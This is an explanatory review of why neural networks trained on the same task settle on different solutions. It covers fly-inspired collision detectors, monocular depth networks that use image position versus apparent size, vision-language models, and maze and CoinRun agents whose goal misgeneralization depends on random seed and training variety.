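|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 45 | 142 | 13 |
| Linear | 256 | 49 | 119 | 32 |
| Rectified inhibition | 1 | 44 | 39 | 117 |
| Rectified inhibition | 128 | 55 | 38 | 107 |
| Rectified inhibition | 192 | 58 | 12 | 130 |
| Rectified inhibition | 256 | 64 | 10 | 126 |

In the linear model, inward networks outnumbered outward ones by at least about two to one at every size tested. Networks of the same type had almost identical filters, whatever their starting weights, so the seed mostly determined which of a few distinct solutions a network learned. In the wheeled robot's linear controller, by contrast, every seed gave a slightly different mixture of signals.

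The training also included a mild penalty on large weights. In the wheeled robot's controller, such a penalty erases starting differences because the perfect solutions form one connected plane, so training can move the weights along it without making the controller worse. Inward and outward filters are more like two separate valleys. A network would have to get worse to move from one to the other, and a mild penalty isn't enough to make it do so. Zhou and colleagues found that the strength of the penalty made little difference to their main results.

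### Why an inward filter can detect a collision

A collision detector can respond to motion toward the center of its field because objects that come from the side can produce this motion. A retreating object also produces it when it shrinks in the middle of the view.

For example, a unit might face straight ahead, with a field that extends 30 degrees in every direction from its center. A sphere approaches the eye along a line 50 degrees to the right. The sphere's center stays at 50 degrees, outside the unit's field, while its outline grows. When the sphere is 2.9 radii away, it extends 20 degrees to either side of its center, so its left edge enters the field at 30 degrees. That edge is at 20 degrees when the sphere is two radii away, and it reaches the middle of the field at 1.3 radii. So for most of the time that the sphere is in the unit's field, the unit's input is an edge moving inward.

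Approaches from the side are also much more common. If hits come equally from all directions, the proportion arriving within an angle θ of a unit's center is (1 − cos θ)/2. That gives 6.7% within 30 degrees and 43.3% between 30 and 90 degrees. Zhou and colleagues found that outward units respond to the first group and inward units to the second, so an inward unit responds to over six times as many hits. It also responds to objects that retreat from the center of its field, but these are relatively rare for the same geometric reason. When the whole scene rotates, motion is inward on one side of the field and outward on the other, so excitation and inhibition tend to cancel in both types.

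An inward unit is active even when nothing moves. An object coming straight at it reduces its activity, but the same object approaches the surrounding units from the side and increases theirs. The network adds up the activity of all the units, so the total can still rise. In an outward network, a few units that face the object respond strongly and the rest stay nearly silent, whereas in an inward network more units respond, each more weakly.

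With one unit, the inward solution is better, so the two solutions are not yet equally sufficient. The 45 outward networks had reached a worse solution that no small change to the weights could improve. As the number of units grows, every direction has some unit facing it, so the advantage of covering the sides shrinks. Above 32 units, both types score almost perfectly on standard measures of how well they separate hits from everything else. Their errors still differ somewhat, with outward networks better at rejecting misses and retreats and inward networks better at rejecting rotations.

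### The unit's design changes the odds

In the fly, inhibition reaches LPLC2 through intermediate neurons, which might pass on a signal only when it exceeds a threshold. The second model includes this step. It uses separate filters for excitation and inhibition, and rectifies the inhibition (sets negative values to zero) before subtracting it from the excitation.

Zhou and colleagues report that the chance of an outward solution in this model rises from about 50% with one unit to almost 90% with 256. These percentages exclude the runs that ended as neither type, which were more than half of the total. Of all 200 runs with 256 units, 64 (32%) were outward. The rise comes more from a loss of inward solutions than from a gain in outward ones. Inward solutions fell from 39 to 10, mostly between 128 and 192 units.

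A different change to the linear model had the opposite effect. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the rectifier on each unit's output with an exponential linear unit, which lets small negative values through, networks with fewer than 32 units learned only inward filters. Outward filters appeared more often as the number of units increased, but remained the minority. One possible reason is that a rectified unit has zero gradient while its output is zero, and outward units output zero most of the time. Training may therefore be unable to change an outward filter once it starts to form. An exponential linear unit always has a nonzero gradient, so a small network could still switch to the better inward solution.

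Whatever the mechanism, which of the two solutions a network learned depended on chance in one design but not in another, although the task was the same. A researcher who trained hundreds of small networks with exponential units, and no other kind, could have concluded that collision detection has only one solution.

The design also affects how much solutions of the same type vary. Outward filters in the linear model were nearly identical, but outward networks with rectified inhibition differed in their responses to new stimuli. Some, for example, responded strongly to moving stripes, unlike the fly's neuron.

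### A rotating background did not remove either solution

The reviewers of *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions* suggested that a harder task might reduce the number of viable solutions. Zhou and colleagues tried this by adding a rotating background to half of the hits, misses and retreats. The sphere rotated with the background, as it would appear to a fly turning while something approaches.

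Both solutions persisted. Performance fell for both, but it fell further for the inward networks, so the outward ones now did better.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the contravariance principle, the view that harder tasks narrow the choice of solutions. The harder task did narrow the set of best solutions, because the two types no longer performed equally well, but training still produced both types. An engineer could train several networks and keep the best, but training only one might still produce the inward type.

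The result also complicates the distinction between extra work and separation. In the linear controller, separating two signals was enough to remove one of them, because training could always move toward the better weights. The rotating background partly separated the two filter types by making one less accurate, but networks that had found the inward solution stayed there. When a network's loss has several valleys, separation has to make a solution so bad that training leaves it or never enters it in order to remove it. One harder task in one small model can't show how often this happens in larger networks, which can change in many more directions.

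### Why the fly might have the outward form

*Ultra-selective looming detection from radial motion opponency* (2017) reported the discovery that individual LPLC2 neurons respond strongly to motion outward from the center of their receptive field and that inward motion inhibits them. They don't respond to contraction, rotation of the whole scene or changes in brightness.

The outward units in the 256-unit linear model reproduced many measurements from real LPLC2 neurons, including their responses to expanding bars and the inhibition caused by motion at the edge of the field. They tracked an object's angular size more closely than its speed, although their only input was motion. A larger outline activates more motion detectors, so the total signal depends on size. The inward units did not match the recordings. The comparison is qualitative, but the match is impressive because the network was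 never trained on neural data.

However, of the 168 linear networks with 256 units that learned either type of filter, only 49 (29%) learned the outward one, which the fly has. Someone who knew only the task and this model would have guessed that the fly's filter was inward. Unless the outward filter is an accident of evolution, something besides accuracy in the original task must have favored it.

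The rotating background is one candidate, since real flies turn while they watch for predators. But Zhou and colleagues told the reviewers that they knew of no recordings of LPLC2 with such a background, so it isn't clear that the neuron can do this harder task. Rectified inhibition is another candidate because it makes inward solutions rare in a population as large as the fly's, but it is uncertain whether the fly's inhibitory neurons rectify their signals this way.

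The fly also has to know where the object is. *Synaptic gradients transform object location to action* (Dombrovski, Peek and colleagues, 2023) studied a second type of looming neuron, LC4. The LC4 neurons that view the area in front connect more strongly to a neuron that makes the fly lean back before jumping, and those that view the area behind to one that makes it lean forward. When the researchers silenced the neuron for leaning back, most flies jumped forward, straight at an object approaching from the front. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks only to detect whether a collision was coming. A network that also had to determine the object's direction might favor outward units, because the outward units that respond are the ones facing the object, while in an inward network the response is spread over the units around it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the outward network's sparser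 response could make objects easier to locate, but they didn't test this.

The distribution of threats also matters. *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation* (Dombrovski, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reports that LPLC2 neurons viewing the upper part of the visual field make more connections to the giant fiber than those viewing the lower part. Flies made a larger share of their fastest takeoffs when an object loomed from above, and this dependence on height disappeared when the researchers blocked LPLC2. In the trained networks, every unit has the same influence and hits come equally from all sides, the assumption that made side approaches so numerous. The researchers also traced the differences in wiring to graded amounts of particular recognition molecules on the neurons. The fly's circuit is therefore largely a product of evolution, which may escape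 poor solutions that trap gradient descent.

Copying more of the fly's anatomy does not settle which solution a network learns. Networks called FlyNet or flyvis take the wiring of 65 types of neuron from a map of the fly's visual system, and training on a motion task sets the remaining parameters. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) notes that the original results were averages over 50 networks with the same configuration, and that individual networks can deviate from the known tuning of the neurons. According to *FlyHack* (2026), Karaneen and colleagues retrained such networks in 2026 and found that similar task performance does not reliably identify the ones whose tuning matches experiments. *FlyHack* also cites a 2025 result by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can resolve much of this ambiguity.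 A few internal measurements can therefore sometimes distinguish networks that many behavioral tests on the original task can't.

### Regressive motion and other signs of a collision

Both of the network's solutions use the pattern of motion that a stationary observer sees around an approaching object. Chalupka, Dickinson and Perona (2016), in *Generalized regressive motion*, proposed a different feature for animals that are themselves moving.

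*Regressive motion* is motion from back to front across an observer's view. Suppose two flies walk at constant speed along paths that cross. The fly that will reach the crossing point second sees the other move from back to front until the other gets there, while the fly that will arrive first sees motion from front to back. If each fly stops when it sees regressive motion, the later one waits and the earlier one walks on. Looming doesn't determine which fly goes first, because each sees the other grow.

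Regressive motion alone fails for a stationary wall, because everything on a wall straight ahead moves outward as the fly approaches. The generalized version fixes this by using the fact that each eye sees slightly past the midline. The left eye responds to any rightward motion in its view. On the left side of the fly that means motion from back to front, but in the narrow strip beyond the midline it means motion outward from the center, which a wall does produce. The right eye does the same in mirror image. *Generalized Regressive Motion* (2015), the preprint of the paper, proves that a fly heading for a wall will always receive this signal before contact, at any chosen threshold. The proof works because a point's angular speed is

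angular speed = |xv − yu| / d²,

where (x, y) is the point's position relative to the observer, (u, v) is its relative velocity and d is its distance. Close to the wall, d² becomes so small that the signal exceeds any threshold.

A signal that occurs before every collision is useful only if it doesn't also occur all the time. A fly that stopped at the slightest regressive motion would be safe but could hardly move. Chalupka and colleagues therefore simulated groups of ten flies in a small arena and measured how many collisions they avoided and how many of their stops were necessary. When flies that used looming avoided 95% of collisions, 75% of their stops were unnecessary. Generalized regressive motion gave a better tradeoff between safety and mobility.

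The comparison probably overstates the advantage of regressive motion over looming, because the simulated looming detector could mistake two separate flies moving apart for one expanding object, which a better detector might avoid. The regressive motion signal is also weak just when a collision is most certain, because two flies due to reach the crossing point at the same moment each see the other in an almost constant direction. The preprint describes a simulated collision of this kind. For a wheeled robot in a room of stationary boxes, looming and generalized regressive motion could both work well, and finding out which one its controller used would require other moving robots.

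Real flies appear to use features similar to both solutions. Tanaka and Clark (2022), in *Neural mechanisms to exploit positional geometry for collision avoidance*, found that walking flies slow down in response to how objects on near-collision courses change position. A conference abstract on the same work, Tanaka (2022), *Neural mechanisms for collision avoidance exploiting positional geometry*, specifies that the trigger is a small object moving from back to front. Silencing and activating LPLC1 neurons showed that they are necessary and sufficient for the slowing. Looming instead triggers the escape jump, through LPLC2 neurons. The fly can keep both collision features because it uses them for different actions.

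It also combines features for a single action. The giant fiber receives an object's size from LPLC2 and its speed from LC4. *The Drosophila escape motor circuit shows differential vulnerability to aging* reports that these two cell types provide 98.5% of the giant fiber's direct input connections from the visual system.

Brightness is another cue, because an approaching object usually changes the amount of light reaching the eye as it grows in the image. In *Dynamic trajectory cues drive sequenced integration in approach detectors*, Vashistha, Matos and colleagues (2026) separated the two cues with a stimulus that changed in brightness but didn't expand. Both flies and humans perceived it as approaching. In flies, the team identified neurons behind the evasive responses to both cues. These neurons responded extra strongly to the combination only when the brightness changed first, which is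 the order in which the cues become detectable as an object approaches. A conflict test that only measures which of two cues an animal follows would miss this, because the neurons use both cues and their order.

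## Judging distance from one camera image: position or apparent size

Apparent size and vertical position in the image, two of the features available to the wheeled robot, are also the main cues to a car's distance in a single photograph. A depth network, which estimates the distance to every point in an image, can use either. Training on driving data may not determine which one it learns, because the two almost always indicate the same distance when the camera is fixed and the road is flat.

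Both methods rely on similar triangles. Suppose a camera has a focal length of f, measured in pixels, and an obstacle of real height H appears h pixels tall. Its distance is

Z = fH/h.

Now suppose the camera is level, at height Y above flat ground, and the obstacle touches the ground y pixels below the center of the image. Then

Z = fY/y.

The apparent-size formula requires the obstacle's real height, so a network that uses it has to recognize what the obstacle is. The position formula works for anything that stands on the ground, but it requires the camera's height and tilt.

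For example, a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels is 1.6 m above the road and views a car 1.5 m tall. If the car appears 75 pixels tall and its tires meet the road 80 pixels below the image center, the first formula gives 700 × 1.5 / 75 = 14 m and the second gives 700 × 1.6 / 80 = 14 m. At twice the distance, both pixel counts halve and both formulas give 28 m.

The formulas agree whenever y/h = Y/H. If the camera's height and the cars' heights never change, y is always the same multiple of h, and a network can use either without changing its output. KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings, nearly meets these conditions because its camera was fixed to one car, the roads are mostly flat, and most cars are about equally tall.

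In other situations, position and apparent size give different distances. A van 2 m tall at 14 m appears 100 pixels tall, so a network that uses apparent size and assumes the height of a car would place it at 10.5 m, while its position in the image still gives 14 m. If the camera instead tilts down by one degree, everything in the image moves up by about 12 pixels. The position formula then gives about 16.5 m for the car at 14 m and about 40 m for the car at 28 m, while apparent size hardly changes.

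### Cars pasted onto the road

Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, ran a conflict test on four depth networks, including MonoDepth. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into empty lanes in other images, simulating distances of one to three times the original. In one set of images, the cars' position and size both changed with distance, as they do in reality. In another set only the position changed, and in a third only the size changed.

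When both position and apparent size changed, three of the networks estimated the distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only position changed, all four estimates still roughly followed the distance. When only size changed, none of the estimates changed, including when a car was shrunk to a third of its size with its tires on the same spot.

A network that relies on position needs to correct for the camera's tilt, which it could do by measuring y from the horizon instead of from the center of the image. MonoDepth made only part of this correction. In ordinary KITTI images, when the true horizon moved by one pixel, the horizon implied by the network's depth map moved by 0.60 pixels on average. The true horizon varied little in these images, and errors in measuring it may have lowered that figure. In an earlier version of the paper, van Dijk and de Croon report 0.71 pixels for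 a second test, in which they imitated larger tilts by cropping the images at different heights. If a network corrects 71% of a one-degree tilt, the position formula gives a distance of about 31 m for the car that is actually 28 m away. The other three networks also corrected too little.

The network also has to find where an obstacle touches the ground. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place. Both appeared once the researchers added a black shadow underneath, although the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors. In further tests, a black bottom edge had to be at least 13 pixels thick to bring the estimated distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge didn't work, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow under it,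 so the shadow was a reliable sign of an obstacle in training.

Van Dijk and de Croon tested one trained copy of each of four networks. All four used position, but copies trained from other seeds might have used size. Still, if each training run had been equally likely to produce a network that used position or one that used size, all four would have used position only one time in 16. A shared bias toward position is more likely, especially since the networks differed in architecture and training method.

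The cause of that bias is less clear. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that it comes from either too little variation in the training data or the convolutional design, which handles shifts in an image better than changes of scale. *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) conjectures that networks rely on position because almost every training image contains it, while fewer contain other useful cues. Position may also have been slightly more accurate, since cars vary in height more than KITTI's camera did. In that case, the networks learned the better predictor rather than one of two equally good ones.

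Researchers soon tried to reduce this reliance by weakening the link between position and depth in the training data. The 2021 paper joined parts of different images vertically, and *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) used vertical cropping and tiling.

### Equal on KITTI, unequal elsewhere

In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) built one version of a network around each formula. The size version predicts depth for a standard focal length, then rescales it for the actual camera. The position version predicts where the ground below each point would appear in the image, then uses the camera's known height and tilt to calculate the distance. A third version combines the two, and a plain version predicts distance directly. The table gives each version's average error, as a percentage of the true distance, after training on KITTI alone. The other columns show results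 on driving datasets recorded with different cameras.

| Version | KITTI | DrivingStereo | Waymo | Argoverse | DDAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.0 | 25.6 | 31.6 | 46.3 | 16.1 |
| Size | 5.8 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Position | 5.7 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Both | 5.7 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 11.8 |

On KITTI the four versions are within 0.4 points of each other, so a test there gives little reason to prefer one. They differ widely on other datasets. Position did better on Waymo, whose cameras are mounted much higher, and size did better on Argoverse. These results show that the choice of feature can affect performance on other datasets, but they don't show which feature a plain network learns. Even the size version could partly use position, since nothing in its design prevents this.

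In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only the camera's height changes. They trained car detectors in a driving simulator with the camera at the height of a passenger car, then raised or lowered it. A higher camera makes the point where a car meets the road appear lower in the image, as if the car were nearer. On average, the detector GUP Net placed cars 0.63 m too near when the camera was 0.76 m higher and 0.53 m too far away when it was 0.70 m lower.

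The errors are in the direction that reliance on position predicts, but they are small. If the training camera was about 1.6 m above the road, a detector that used only the position formula would place a car that is 20 m away more than 6 m too near. GUP Net therefore probably relied mostly on something else, such as size. Its small errors still lowered its score on a strict detection measure from 53.8 to 7.2 with the higher camera. Kumar and colleagues raised this to 27.3 by averaging the detector's estimate with a ground-plane estimate, which tends to err in the opposite direction. A detector trained at the new height scored 62.3.

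### Depth networks trained on many cameras

Current depth networks learn from far more varied images, often millions from many cameras. No single focal length or camera height fits them all, so a network has to infer the camera's details from the image or receive them as input.

Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, tested this by cropping photographs and enlarging the crops to full size, which has the same effect as a longer focal length. Nothing in the scene moves, so the estimated distances should stay the same. At a threefold zoom, the distances estimated by the small version of Depth Anything V2, a widely used network, fell to about 35% of their original values. For three networks that estimate the focal length themselves, distances fell to roughly 70%, and the estimated focal lengths rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1 instead of 3. Metric3D v2, which receives the correct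 focal length as an input, kept its distances nearly constant.

A zoom about the center of the image enlarges h and y equally, so a network that assumes a fixed focal length makes the same error with either formula, and the error alone can't show whether the network uses position or size. However, the zoom brought people, cars and furniture closer in Depth Anything V2's estimates by about as much as walls, floors and roads. A network that calculated each distance from an object's known height couldn't do so for a road, so the network probably sets one overall scale for the image. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) likewise attributes most of the remaining failures of such networks in everyday scenes to overall scale.

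Noor and Arifin also retrained Depth Anything V2 to give the same distances with and without zoom. This largely worked, but the network learned to use blur as a new shortcut, because enlarging a crop makes it blurry. After retraining, blurring a KITTI image without zooming changed the estimated depth by 29.6%, up from 1.1%. When the researchers added blurred images without zoom to the training, the effect fell to 4.9%. As with the matt black boxes in the robot's room, ruling out one feature led the network to rely on another. The final version was also less accurate on ordinary KITTI images, with an average error of 17.5% instead of 13.8%.

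Varied training has not removed the influence of vertical position either. *SpatialArena* (2026) finds that current models rely on the ground being at the bottom of the image and the sky at the top, a pattern they learn from upright photographs. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, measured the effect of this reliance by rotating test images. Depth Anything V2's error rose from 9.6% on level images to 10.9% with rotations of up to 15 degrees and 12.7% with rotations of up to 90 degrees. The KITTI networks failed much more severely on new cameras, but Tang and colleagues adjusted each prediction's overall scale before scoring it, which hides errors in absolute distance.

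Tang and colleagues then trained a similar network on randomly rotated images, so that vertical position indicated depth less reliably. Its error with rotations of up to 90 degrees fell from 13.5% to 11.9%. It fell further, to 10.6%, when they also trained the network on other tasks, such as judging whether one object partly hides another. These extra tasks seem to have helped, but the researchers chose them because their answers don't depend on rotation, so other tasks might not help.

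Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, which tested nine depth networks on computer-generated scenes. Rotating the camera or changing its focal length disturbed the estimates more than moving or rotating an object did. But the researchers rescaled and shifted each prediction to fit the object's true depth, so their main scores reflect the object's shape, not its distance from the camera.

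Current networks may also have more features to choose from than the two formulas suggest. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found internal features for converging lines, shadows and changes in texture in DINO, the family of image networks that Depth Anything V2 builds on. *DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark for large vision models, tests for six depth cues that people use, including size and height in the image.

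### Position against size in vision-language models

Unlike the test with pasted cars, none of these tests of current depth networks varied position and size separately. The closest recent equivalent is a test of vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven of these models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In some rendered scenes, the farther object looked larger or was lower in the image than the nearer one.

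Both conflicts misled the models, and position misled eight of the eleven more than size did. One model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, chose the nearer object only 7.4% of the time when position was misleading, far below the 50% expected from guessing. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) also finds that many such models use vertical position as a shortcut for depth, and some use size the same way.

Position is the better guide in ordinary photographs too. Zou and Marttinen found that when two objects clearly differed in vertical position in the image, the lower one was closer 76.3% of the time, whereas when two objects clearly differed in apparent size, the larger one was closer only 58.1% of the time. This may be why the models relied more on position, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

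The models' internal activity often contained the right answer even when their output was wrong. When position was misleading, a simple readout of Qwen3-VL-8B's activity identified the nearer object in 99.0% of cases, but the model answered correctly in 42.8%. Strengthening this signal without changing the weights raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%. The same intervention helped Google's Gemma 4 models much less on rendered scenes and made them less accurate on real photographs.

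## Maze agents that differ only in their random seed

In driving images, one cue to distance may be slightly more accurate or easier to learn than the other. Features can be made more equal in a video game, because researchers control what every object looks like. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line's position varied, so the agent had to recognize it by its color or shape, either of which was enough.

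The conflict test replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used a yellow gem as the training goal, and the agent then chose a yellow star over a red gem. Both results suggest that the agents had learned to go by color, which image networks also tend to prefer over shape.

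Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of this game and tested them in more than 10 million runs. They found that the agents' choices depended largely on something more arbitrary than a preference for color, and that changing the random seed could reverse those choices.

### A simpler maze and two measures

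The original game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 levels and found that the line had disappeared completely in about half of them, while the gem had disappeared in only 20%. The agent may therefore sometimes have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible.

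To fix this, they drew the objects in pure colors and used only 5-by-5 mazes. They also removed dead ends, so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the simpler game preserved the original effect.

They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the mazes used in training. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and measured two things:

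- Preference is the share of runs in which the agent reaches a particular object before the other one. An agent can step on an object by accident while heading for the other, and in a test with an invisible object this happened in about 20% of runs. An agent that reaches an object first 80% of the time therefore counts as having a full preference for it.
- Capability is the average number of steps an agent takes to reach an object. A trained agent takes about 4 steps, and one that moves at random takes about 96.

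The second measure is needed because an agent that reaches each object half the time could be navigating well to the nearer one or just wandering. The average can be misleading when an agent gets stuck in a few mazes, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that this was rare.

### Yellow is red plus green

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents navigated well and strongly preferred the gem. Several others navigated well but had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Some agents therefore seemed to follow color in one test and shape in the other.

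This happens because of how a computer stores an image. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is a mixture of red and green with no blue, so the yellow line appears in the red and green grids, and an agent can find it using either. The table lists which grids show each object against a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
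|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the goal using only the green channel. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent goes to the gem, because only the gem is visible in that channel. If the line is green instead, both objects are visible, and the line looks exactly as the yellow line did in training, so the agent goes to it. An agent that uses only the red channel does the opposite in both tests. Neither agent has a general preference for color or shape, although a single test could suggest that it does.

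Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the patterned backgrounds explained why so few agents chose the red line when so many chose the green one. The backgrounds' colors are unevenly distributed among the three channels, which can make the goal stand out more in one channel than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines became much more similar. Given a choice between the two, these agents split about evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

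The background patterns seem to have pushed most seeds toward the same choice, as the difference in scale between signals did in the wheeled robot's linear controller. The patterns could also help explain why Langosco and colleagues found the same preference across ten seeds. If they had used a green line, the results might have varied from seed to seed.

The two channels weren't perfectly matched even on a black background. Agents that preferred the red line navigated somewhat worse than those that preferred the green line, perhaps because of the colors of the walls or the mouse.

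### What the color channels leave unexplained

If each agent used only one channel, its choice between a red and a green line would predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel should choose the green line in the first test and the gem in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with a linear regression across the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. The R-squared was 0.56, so the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

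The relationship is fairly strong, but weaker than they expected. Chance in the test runs can't explain much of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 mazes per test the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Some of that 44% may come from agents that use both channels, since their choices need not follow a straight line.

Other agents had clearly learned something about shape. One of them, named Agent-8894 after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel couldn't have seen the red line and would have gone to the gem. Agent-8894 may have learned to look for lines first and to prefer green ones.

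Another result is harder to explain. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, a goal visible only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization, since the agents had no choice of channel. But when they tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The yellow line is identical to the training line in the red channel, so an agent that used only this channel should have preferred the line to the gem.

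Ramanauskas and Şimşek leave this result unexplained. The agents' response to green at the goal may have depended on their starting weights, as in the linear controller. The goal never contained green during training, so little else would have determined how an agent responded to a goal that did. The extra green in the yellow line might then have attracted some agents and repelled others. Nobody has tested this, and the green channel may have received some training from the walls and the mouse.

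### One agent in 512

A few agents in the first experiments behaved unlike the rest. To look for more, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White contains red, green and blue, so there were three channels an agent could use. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair, and searched the results for unusual combinations of preference and capability.

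Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Although trained on a white line, two agents did not prefer it to a yellow line, apparently because they ignored blue, the only color channel in which the lines differ. Agent-2505 had no color preference and navigated well in every test. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines, but did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

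Agent-439 is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization among them, because it skillfully pursued an object that almost no other agent would have chosen. With 22 measurements for each agent, some extreme values were bound to appear. One agent, for instance, seemed to have circular preferences among three colors, but they were so weak that the researchers attributed them to chance. Agent-439's preference was strong across 1,000 mazes, so it is unlikely to have come from chance variation in testing.

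The frequency of such agents is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 2% chance of getting one of them, and training 100 raises the chance to 18%. Retraining with a few new seeds can therefore reveal two common solutions, but it will usually miss a rare one.

### A coin at the end of every level

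Langosco and colleagues also tested whether more varied training would prevent this kind of error. They used CoinRun, the game described earlier, in which the agent starts at the left and only the coin gives a reward. During training, the coin was next to a wall at the far right, so an agent could earn the full reward by going to the coin, going to the wall or moving right.

The agents that ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere had trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The researchers also tested what the agent did when it could pass through the end wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

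The part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two parts trained together on the same levels but came to depend on different substitutes for the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin still touches it sometimes, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, and recordings show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

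Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different learning algorithm and ten seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which is good evidence that the agents had been collecting it by accident.

Koch and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. With 2% of levels changed, agents ran past the coin about a third as often as before. In the published version, they extended the range to 20% and found that more random placement helped further.

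This is the clearest case so far of varied training separating two candidate goals. Hundreds of millions of training steps with the coin at the end did not favor the coin over the right-hand side as a goal. A few levels with the coin elsewhere did, and they required little additional skill. In the terms used for the linear controller, these levels added separation but hardly any work.

Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. But modest variation in the goal's position isn't always enough. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

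### How many levels have to separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how large the share of separating levels has to be for standard training to produce the intended behavior. They built three maze games, each with an intended goal and a substitute. The two goals led to the same or nearly the same behavior in most training levels and to different behavior in the rest, which are the separating levels. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows roughly how many were needed.

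| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In two of these games, agents still pursued the wrong goal when several percent of training levels provided evidence against it, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not always enough.

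Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training can fail when only a small share of levels separates the goals. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 point per level, and 1% of levels separate the goals. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses nothing on the other 99% and at most one point on each separating level, so its average score is at most 0.01 points below the best possible. If training only gets within 0.01 points of the best score, it may return this agent.

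The proof shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because it doesn't account for which solution the network learns more easily. Longer training should help, because it can bring the score closer to the maximum. In the game with the dish, substantially longer training did make agents slightly more reliable.

A more efficient remedy is to show the agent more of the levels on which it does badly. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. An agent that pursues the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. Training methods that select high-regret levels therefore repeat the levels that distinguish the two goals more often, and nobody has to identify those goals in advance.

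In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried produced the intended behavior when only 1% of levels separated the goals. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In the game with keys and chests, one version estimated it from the agent's own past scores and did worse than standard training. Selecting levels also can't help when none of them separates the goals. The researchers solved this by letting the program edit levels in ways that could create separating ones.

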